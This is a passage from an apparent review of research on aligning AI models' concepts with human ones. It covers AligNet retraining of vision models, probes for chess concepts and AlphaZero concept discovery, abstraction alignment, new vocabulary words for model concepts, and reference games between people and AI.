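Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to the pair lizard and dog, 0.2 to lizard and fern, and 0.1 to dog and fern. A student that gives these pairs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.63. If training moves the student to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.10. The student now leaves out the fern, as the teacher does, but training continues to adjust it because its probability for lizard and dog is still lower than the teacher's. Another penalty keeps the student's parameters near their original values. According to MPI CBS's *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), this retraining takes several orders of magnitude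 less computation than training a model from scratch.

### Agreement at three levels

The researchers tested the student models on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements they collected from 473 people, with five answers for each triplet of pictures. Some triplets show pictures from three categories and test broad distinctions. Others show three pictures from one category and test fine distinctions. The rest show two pictures from one category and one from another, and test whether the model finds the boundary between the two categories.

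In the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) list each model's scores before and after retraining. A score is the percentage of triplets on which the model's answer matched the majority answer of the five people. The three ViT models are ImageNet classifiers of increasing size, CapPa was trained to write captions, the DINO models were trained on images alone, and SigLIP is a smaller relative of the teacher.

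| Model | Broad distinctions | Fine distinctions | Category boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
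| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Agreement among people | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, the largest classifier was almost perfect at category boundaries but barely better than guessing on broad distinctions. This fits the 2022 tests of vision models, which found a weak link between ImageNet accuracy and human-like similarities. After retraining, all seven models scored between 66 and 69 percent on broad distinctions. They improved less on fine distinctions, but the researchers were surprised to see any improvement there, since the THINGS choices compare different kinds of object.

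For broad distinctions and category boundaries, the retrained models scored higher than the agreement among people. This is possible because a model is compared with the majority of all five people, while each person is compared with the majority of the other four. Suppose three people choose a starfish as the odd one out and two choose a cat. A model that chooses the starfish scores 100 percent on this triplet. For each person who chose the starfish, the other four are split two against two, so that person matches half the time if ties are broken at random. For each person who chose the cat, the other four favour the starfish, so there is no match. The human figure for the triplet is therefore (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 30 percent.

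A model that reliably picks the popular answer can thus score higher than the typical person, who sometimes holds a minority view. The 61.9 percent is not a noise ceiling like the one for THINGS, where the model has to predict one person's answer. Models that score near 69 percent may still have room to improve.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered the same questions from a prompt, scored 61.3 percent on both broad and fine distinctions and 89.9 percent on boundaries. On broad distinctions, it did better than any of the vision models did before retraining, but Google has since released much stronger models.

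### What the human judgements contributed

A student could improve because of the human judgements or because it is copying a stronger model. To separate the two, the researchers also trained students on soft labels from the original teacher, without the affine map. In another comparison, they fitted an affine map to each student's own embeddings and did no retraining. These are the scores on broad distinctions:

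| Model | Original | Map only | Original teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

For SigLIP, the map alone did almost as well as the whole procedure. Its embeddings must already have contained the information people use, but with the wrong weights, as the 2022 tests of vision models had suggested. The map did little for ViT-B, which improved substantially only when its network changed. About 20 points of its 32-point gain came from copying the original teacher, without any human judgements. DINOv2 got worse when it copied the original teacher but improved when it copied the adapted one.

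*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared nine AligNet models with their originals. The average odd-one-out score rose from 48.0 to 57.9 percent, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity in the inferior temporal cortex rose from .352 to .404. Making a model fit human behaviour can therefore also bring it somewhat closer to the brain. However, the comparison did not include models trained to copy the original teacher, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model.

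### The lizard and its new neighbours

Before retraining, ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed lizards near other animals and further from unrelated things.

The same happened across the hierarchy. The researchers measured how much the distance between pairs of pictures changed, relative to the average change across all pairs. In ViT-B, two pictures of the same narrow category, such as two golden retrievers, moved closer by about 1.7 standard deviations. Pictures that shared only a basic category, such as a poodle and a golden retriever, moved closer by 1.5, and those that shared only a broad category, such as a poodle and an owl, by 0.75. Pictures from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved apart by 0.4.

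The method gave the student models some of the structure of categories and levels, though not a list of them, because two pictures in every triplet came from the same cluster. The clusters came from a teacher model that the researchers had already fitted to human judgements.

The human judgements mattered here too. When ViT-B learned from the original teacher, pictures within the same narrow category moved apart, apparently because of superficial differences such as colour and style. The researchers then picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which this version and the AligNet version disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content. People's ratings correlated with the AligNet version's similarities at .64 and with the other version's at −.12. Choosing pairs this way exaggerates the overall difference between the versions, but each of the 49 people agreed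 more with the AligNet version on average.

### Uncertainty and response times

People take longer over hard choices. In Levels, the median response time was 2.0 seconds for category boundaries, 3.1 for fine distinctions and 3.3 for broad ones. The researchers compared these times with the entropy of the probabilities each model gave the three possible pairs. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more even. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.16 bits, while three equal probabilities have the maximum of about 1.58.

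On broad distinctions, the original models' entropy had little or no relation to people's response times, with correlations between −.01 and .18. The *Nature* paper reports correlations between .48 and .51 after retraining, while the preprint's supplement reports values closer to .4, and about .5 for category boundaries. The retrained models were more likely to be uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. This is partly because the soft labels passed on estimates of human uncertainty, though those estimates came from different pictures.

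### Practical gains

The researchers also tested whether retraining helped with ordinary image recognition. They used one-shot classification, in which a simple classifier learns each category from the model's embedding of a single labelled picture. Performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of images, and DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

Another test measured performance under distribution shift, when new pictures differ systematically from those used in training. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. All the retrained models improved on this test. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

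Most of the one-shot gains came from copying a good model on well-chosen triplets, and the human judgements added only a small part. Students of the original teacher improved nearly as much as students of the adapted teacher, though the difference was statistically significant. The gains also shrink as the starting model improves. SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, and the newer SigLIP 2 gained little or lost accuracy on variations of ImageNet. The statement from MPI CBS that the models show "no loss in performance" is therefore too strong.

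MPI CBS also quotes Andrew Lampinen, one of the researchers, as saying that more human-like representations are more interpretable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested this claim on a range of vision models, using Levels among other datasets. Agreement with people on fine distinctions did not correlate significantly with any of three measures of interpretability. However, the p-values imply a sample of about six models, which is too few to rule out a relationship. The paper concludes that interpretability depends on whether a model organises its features around the broad categories people use, which is where AligNet changes models most.

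### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that models with either high or low alignment with humans would learn better from a few examples than models in between. This suggests that moving a poorly aligned model only part of the way towards human judgements could make it worse at such learning.

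Their argument imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering questions such as "is it closer to a dog than to a fern?" If the two disagree on a proportion ε of such questions, each answer carries this many bits of useful information:

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

At 10 percent disagreement, each answer carries about 0.53 bits, so the student needs at least 1.9 answers for every useful bit. At 30 percent it needs at least 8.4, and at 50 percent the answers carry no information. At 90 percent each answer also carries 0.53 bits, because the student can reverse the answers if they are known to be usually wrong.

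Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Few-shot learning and robustness to unusual pictures were best in the most aligned models and worst in those with middling alignment. On ImageNet-A, the five most aligned models (by one of three measures) averaged 59.9 percent, the five nearest average alignment 10.3 percent, and the five least aligned 30.9 percent. A model's distance from average alignment accounted for about a fifth of the variation in one-shot learning.

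The data fit the theory less well than the U shape suggests. The theory puts the lowest point at 50 percent agreement, but the test measured distance from the average model, whatever its level of agreement. A model with no relation to human judgements would agree with about half of them, so the theory would place it at the bottom of the U, not at the top of the left side. A group of five models can also reflect a single family. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, and such families may account for much of the left side.

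AligNet allows a better test because it changes how closely the same model aligns with people. Its final results are compatible with a U, since its students ended up highly aligned, but the students of the original teacher are more informative. On broad comparisons from the collection of human ratings that Sucholutsky and Griffiths used, ViT-B's correlation with people rose from .09 to .42 with the original teacher and to .70 with AligNet. If .42 counts as medium alignment, the U predicts that the original teacher's students should have become worse at few-shot learning. They generally became better, by nearly as much as the AligNet students. The U may therefore describe differences between existing models without predicting what happens when a model's alignment changes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's other warning, that human similarity judgements may be the wrong guide altogether in fields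 such as protein folding, still applies.

### One similarity for everyone and every purpose

AligNet gives each pair of pictures a fixed similarity, but people's judgements depend on context. Born and colleagues added their context component to AligNet versions of the models they had tested. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| AligNet version of | Unadjusted | Adjusted, without context | Adjusted, with context |
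|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context added about nine points to each model, so AligNet had not already provided this gain. Here too, the triplets favour models that use context, so the true benefit of context is probably smaller. AligNet helped ViT most. Even with context, the original ViT reached only 53.9 percent, less than the AligNet version without context.

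The teacher also learns from answers pooled across people. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adapts DreamSim, a model of image similarity trained on many people's judgements, to each participant. It then uses these personal versions to fine-tune models that predict each participant's brain activity. The fine-tuned models correlated with the participant's own similarity judgements at .377 on average, compared with .314 for the personal version of DreamSim alone. Both correlations are modest, so most of the variation in an individual's judgements remains unexplained.

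### Language models

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues expect similar problems in language models, because predicting the next word mainly requires distinguishing between likely words, not relating them to remote ones. Work on language in 2026 has been narrower than AligNet. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes training a model on people's sensory and motor ratings of words, the area where Xu and colleagues had found language models weakest. This brought the model closer to people and substantially changed which words it represented best. It also helped when the model was tested in a different language, though less than training in that language did. Training on questions and answers barely helped, so the format of the human data mattered as well as its subject.

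Language models can also become more human-like without training on similarity judgements. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) examined how GPT-J, a 2021 language model, represents relations between words, such as being opposites. A function vector is a pattern of activity, extracted from a model, that makes the model apply such a relation to a new word. The researchers fine-tuned these vectors to apply the relations more accurately, then compared them with people's judgements of which pairs of words are related in similar ways. The fine-tuned vectors correlated with these judgements at .79 and .83 in two experiments, compared with .42 and .61 for the model's ordinary activations.

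## Case studies of models in expert domains

The comparisons so far mostly use human judgements about everyday things such as dogs and ferns, whose ordinary meanings no handbook defines. Chess players and medical coders write down, teach and argue about their vocabularies. In such fields, researchers can look inside a single model for a concept that experts have already defined, or for one that the experts lack.

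### Chess concepts in a transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented in the Creative AI track at NeurIPS 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. The model picks a move directly, without searching through possible continuations as most chess programs do. It reads the position and a candidate move as 79 tokens, and each of its 18 layers represents every token by 1,024 numbers.

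The concepts were six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts have labelled by theme. They included centre control and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge.

To find out whether a layer contains a concept, they trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that receives a model's internal numbers and learns to tell whether the concept is present in the input. The model itself does not change. One of the three probes in the study, logistic regression, multiplies the layer's numbers *r* by learned weights *v*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

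$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot r + b)}}$$

The probability that the position contains an outpost is 0.5 if *v* · *r* + *b* is 0, and about 0.88 if it is 2. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, like the direction for "striped" pictures. A second probe, the sparse concept vector, only has to give positions with the concept a higher value than positions without it, using as few of the 1,024 numbers as possible. Both probes use a single token, the one from which the model estimates a move's probability. The third probe, a small neural network, uses all 79 tokens.

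The researchers tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. With logistic regression, accuracy fell from 70–85 percent in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would score 50 percent. They conclude that the representations the model uses to win games become less like human thinking.

Pawn play in the centre has the highest score on standard positions, 85.68 percent. Centre control, which the abstract gives as an example, reached only 77.19 percent. Both figures come from the sparse vector and may overstate its performance. The vector has no threshold for answering yes or no, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs in which it ranks a position with the concept above one without it, which is easier than classifying single positions. If the values follow two normal distributions of equal width, a probe that classifies 79.6 percent of single positions correctly would rank about 88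 percent of pairs correctly.

### Unfamiliar starting positions

Probes might be accurate because they detect familiar arrangements of pieces, since certain openings tend to produce certain structures. Lomasov and colleagues therefore used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back rank start in random order, so memorised openings are useless. Strong players labelled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess.

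| Concept | Sparse vector, standard | Sparse vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
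| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |

The abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent. In the paper's table, the drops across all three probes range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Most of what the probes had learned therefore carried over.

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns. The model's playing strength also falls towards amateur level in Chess960, which supports this reading. But the two sets of positions come from different sources, and a probe can pick up accidental regularities in the set it was trained on, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the model. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for several concepts. The researchers suggest that these positions are harder for the model to parse, but 240 positions are also very few for fitting a thousand weights.

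### Why a concept can fade from view

Low probe accuracy in layer 15 does not show that the model has stopped using a concept, because a probe can miss information that is there. For example, the study's neural probe scored 12 to 17 points lower than the logistic regression on standard positions, even though it could in principle reproduce the regression almost exactly by ignoring every token but one.

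A concept may also move to tokens that the two simpler probes do not read. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features, or recurring patterns of activity, inside Maia-3, a chess model trained to imitate human play. Many of these features respond to tactics such as forks and pins. Others looked obscure when the researchers saw only the board positions that activated them, but became clear once they could see which squares were involved.

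Or the model may already have used the concept. If it has computed, by three layers before the end, that the knight should move to a square, it no longer has to encode that the square is an outpost.

Work on other chess networks also gives a less bleak picture of late layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined how strongly the moves favoured at each of 15 layers reflected concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. This fluctuated erratically up to layer 5 and followed steadier trends after that. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computations of Leela Chess Zero into features and wrote rules in chess terms for some of them. One feature in layer 13 marked squares where the player's queen or rook could give check. Its activations fitted the rule 64.5 percent of the time, and it activated on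 75.2 percent of such squares. Other features, in layer 14, marked the square a piece was about to leave and the square it was about to reach, as one would expect if the network turns concepts into moves. These are selected examples, so they do not show how much of the late layers people can name.

High probe accuracy also does not prove that a model uses a concept. To test for use, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Lin and colleagues did this by subtracting a feature's contribution and measuring the effect on a move's probability. In one position, White could checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gave a higher probability, 35.8 percent, to a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive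 role of one of White's own pawns. Lomasov and colleagues ran no test of this kind, so their results show what the probes could read but not whether the model relies on it.

### Concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still predict many human concepts from its network's activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has but human players lack.

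They could not train probes on labelled examples, since nobody had labels for unknown concepts. They used AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on the most promising line. The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed on the best move, and compared the preferred line with inferior ones. For each position they looked for the sparsest vector *v* that gives the network's activations *z* a higher value along the good line (+) than along a bad one (−):

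$$\text{minimise } \|v\|_1 \quad \text{so that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ at each step } t$$

The quantity being minimised is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, which pushes most of them to zero. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the rejected plans do not. (The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.)

Many vectors found this way fit only one position or repeat what players already know, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students of a useful concept improved faster than students trained on random positions from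 AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers built one set of basic directions from the network's activations for grandmaster games and another from its activations for AlphaZero's games, then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 in a thousand candidates would pass both filters. A concept counts as novel here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero represents them, so grandmasters might already know the concept but rarely get to play it.

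One surviving concept combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. This left Black's king weaker, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called a similar plan in another position "not natural".

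### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

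| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the standard error for such results cannot be below about 0.3. The average gain would still be roughly two to three standard errors from zero, which is suggestive for so small a sample.

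A larger problem is that the experiment had no control group of human players. Schut and colleagues compared their AI students with others trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the test. The players may have just learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this calibre look for such moves anyway. Randomly splitting the puzzles between first and last also evens out difficulty only on average, and with four puzzles per concept, chance could have a large effect on the results. The study makes it plausible that people can learn a machine's concept from examples alone. A control group that studied the same number of unrelated puzzles would show whether the grandmasters had learned the particular concepts they were taught.

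### Comparing a model's confusions with a hierarchy

Probes and concept vectors deal with one concept at a time and do not test whether a model relates concepts as experts do. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares a model's uncertainty with a human-written hierarchy of concepts. The method assumes that a model confuses things it represents as similar. For example, a model that splits its probability between oak and maple has at least identified a tree.

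The method takes the probability a model gives to each possible answer and assigns it to the lowest level of the hierarchy. It then adds up the probabilities at each level above, so the value for "tree" is the sum of the values for all species of tree. Three measures summarise the results.

Abstraction match is the amount by which the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls when one moves up a level:

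$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( H_i^{\text{lower}} - H_i^{\text{upper}} \right)$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs and *H* is the entropy of the values at a level. Suppose that for each of three pictures, a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. For the first picture, the candidates are oak, maple and willow. All are trees, so the entropy at the upper level is 0 and the match is 1.37. For the second, they are shark (0.6), whale (0.2) and dolphin (0.2). In the hierarchy, sharks are fish, while whales and dolphins are aquatic mammals, so the upper level splits 0.6 to 0.4. Its entropy is 0.97 and the match is only 0.40. For the third, the candidates are elephant, mushroom and lamp, which belong to three different groups, so the upper entropy is also 1.37 and the match is 0. The model's top answer has the same probability in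 all three cases, but the errors would be of quite different kinds.

Concept co-confusion measures how often a model splits its probability between two concepts. It adds up the entropy of the pair's values over all inputs and divides by the total that an even split of 0.5 and 0.5 on every input would give. With the values above, whale and dolphin score 0.93 on that one picture. Taken literally, the formula also gives shark and lamp 0.44, although the model gave lamp no probability, so a moderate score does not necessarily indicate confusion. Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest value in another. It can show whether a model gives higher values to specific answers such as "painter" than to general ones such as "artist".

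### Pictures, occupations and hospital records

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier that was right 67.7 percent of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes and 20 broader groups. The classifier was confident of a class, or at least a group, in almost half of its decisions, and these accounted for only 18 percent of its mistakes. About half of its mistakes were on images for which its likely answers included four or more unrelated concepts. The group "people" accounted for 74 percent of its uncertainty about babies, boys, girls, men and women.

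The hierarchy itself caused some of the mismatches. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Confusing a shark with a whale is also reasonable for a model given 32 by 32 pixel images, which are too small to show gills. A low match can mean that the model has the wrong concepts or that the hierarchy's designers had a different purpose.

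The second case study tested five older language models on sentences such as "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in …", using WordNet as the hierarchy. An earlier test compared one specific answer with one general one, and BERT-large scored the specific answer higher in 42 percent of the sentences about locations. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the more specific answers with all the more general ones, the figure rose to 97 percent. But this measure, called subgraph preference, uses only the highest score in each set, which favors larger sets. The same bias affects the finding that BERT-large scored at least one correct description of a person's occupation above every wrong one in only about 1 percent of sentences, because the wrong answers came from a list of more than 1,500 concepts.

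The medical study examined a dataset, MIMIC-III, rather than a model. The dataset contains notes on real hospital stays, which medical coders have labelled with codes for diseases and procedures. The codes come from ICD-9, an international classification that arranges 21,116 concepts in seven levels. Two professional coders and two managers who oversee the use of the codes explored the labels of 3,372 notes. The study used the number of codes in each branch in place of a model's probabilities.

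They found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. They were more troubled by how often "other" and "unspecified" codes appeared together. Good coders ask the doctor for details before settling for such a code, and insurers are more likely to pay when the code is specific. A model could match the labels perfectly and still learn the habit of using vague codes. The World Health Organization had made the codes more specific in the next edition, ICD-10. People therefore organise the same diseases in two conflicting ways, one official and one used by coders in practice, and a model trained on the records would learn the second.

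Seven experts took part in the language and medical studies, in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with others, or test whether its findings help people who work with a model. The method also has nothing to measure when a model is confident, so the classifier that mistook snow for a wolf would pass if it gave "wolf" a probability of 99 percent. The hierarchy treats membership as all or nothing, which leaves out typicality, and it may lack a concept that the model needs. A newer measure called concept frustration is meant to detect such missing concepts.

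### New words for machine concepts

If a model's concept doesn't match any human concept, any existing name for it will mislead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that people should learn. Their example of a misleading name is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would make it clear that researchers still have to find out what the unit represents. They also argue that words tend to have a useful level of detail, because people stop using words that are too narrow to reuse or too broad to be informative.

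The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9 and nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its chance of having found the right number was only about 20 percent, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

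In another test, the researchers used the word for Gemma's own idea of a good answer, defined by the scores Gemma gave its answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. This revealed that Gemma scores refusals low. But the effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

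The most serious objection to coining new words is that existing ones are enough. People can describe an unfamiliar idea by combining words they already have, and if no description conveys a concept, a new label will not make anyone understand it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may always be possible, but reply that it would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

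Their later work gives the objection some support. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise the replies, and used the summary in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the target, compared with 83 percent for the plain-English descriptions. The difference comes almost entirely from one word, which made the model say "like" more often. Without that word, the averages are 90 percent for the new words and 92 percent for the descriptions.

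These seven concepts were already human ones, however, so English was bound to have words for them. A concept with no everyday word is a better test. The researchers trained another word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when given the word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples instead. The researchers did not test a description here, so the result favours new words over examples but does not answer the objection.

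The same study found that even existing words can have meanings for models that dictionaries don't list. When asked for synonyms of a new word that stood for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". The researchers then asked the unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", and its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently take "lack" in this phrase to mean something like brevity.

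People who read a new word in a model's vocabulary also have to learn what it refers to. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had to learn them from example puzzles, without names or descriptions. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. A name would have let the players discuss what they had seen, but they would still have needed the puzzles to understand what it meant.

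## Experiments with people and AI working together

Most of the comparisons so far involve no shared task, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles never had to work alongside it, so these studies cannot show whether mismatched concepts harm people who work with a model. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* that such mismatches can cause harm. People generalise from a few examples, using abstract concepts and ideas about causes, whereas most current models generalise from statistical patterns in large amounts of data. This difference does little harm when both reach the same answer, but it matters when they disagree. If a model predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another, for example, the doctor has to work out why. Ilievski and colleagues call for explanations that translate between the two kinds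 of reasoning, using concepts and relations that both people and models can use. Their paper is a perspective without experiments of its own, and they note that there is little research on how well teams of people and AI generalise.

A mismatch could do harm in at least three ways. A model may misinterpret a person's words or actions. A person may misread a model's explanation. Or a person may trust a model with a task it will fail, because tasks that seem alike to people are not alike for the model.

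### Describing things to each other

Reference games test whether partners understand each other's descriptions. One player, the director, describes one of several pictures, often an abstract figure made of tangram pieces, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. Over several rounds, two people usually settle on short names, so "a person on one leg with an arm out" might become "the skater". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement a conceptual pact.

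Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of AI models and mixed pairs. Pairs of people and pairs of models formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write more like people. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, but mixed pairs were still less accurate and shared less vocabulary than pairs of people or pairs of models.

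Pairs of models succeeded, which suggests that the human-AI pairs failed because the partners were mismatched, not simply because models are bad at seeing or describing the figures. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar tendencies in how they interpret a description.

The word game Codenames shows how a mismatch in representations can produce such misunderstandings. A clue-giver offers one word to lead a teammate to the right words among 25 on the board, and many programs choose the clue by measuring distances between word embeddings. *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings* (2021) gives the example of "duke" as a clue for "slug". A guesser that uses the same Word2Vec embeddings gets it right, but a person probably would not. Two copies of a program can therefore do very well together with clues that people would not understand. *Adapting to Teammates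 in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) points out that a clue-giver with a single language model and no memory will never improve with a partner whose associations differ.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of models succeeded at reference games without forming conceptual pacts, the agreements people reach with a partner about what to call something. In successful rounds, the models used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people. A description that long can mention enough features that the partners hardly need an agreed name.

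Partners with different concepts can still communicate if they can clear up misunderstandings. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) suggests that models were poor at this too. Accuracy was very low when a person described the pictures and a model chose. When the model described them, some people first asked clarifying questions but apparently gave up once they realised that it communicated badly. The models could confirm or correct something when prompted, but did not adapt to their partner's needs. Mixed pairs may therefore do worse partly because they are poor at clearing up misunderstandings, and not only because their concepts differ.

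Simply believing that a partner is a machine may also make a team perform worse. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposedly AI member did worse than all-human teams, especially on harder tasks, although a human expert controlled the "AI". The researchers suspect that the supposed AI's limited ability to adapt to the team's communication contributed, so belief may not fully explain the gap. Either way, a performance gap between all-human and mixed teams is not enough to show that people and AI have different concepts.

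### Inferring what a person wants

A model can misinterpret actions as well as words. Rane and colleagues describe an adult and a young child dividing juice between a tall glass and a wide one. The child has a different concept of quantity and thinks the taller glass always holds more, so the two may disagree about a fair division even if both want equal shares.

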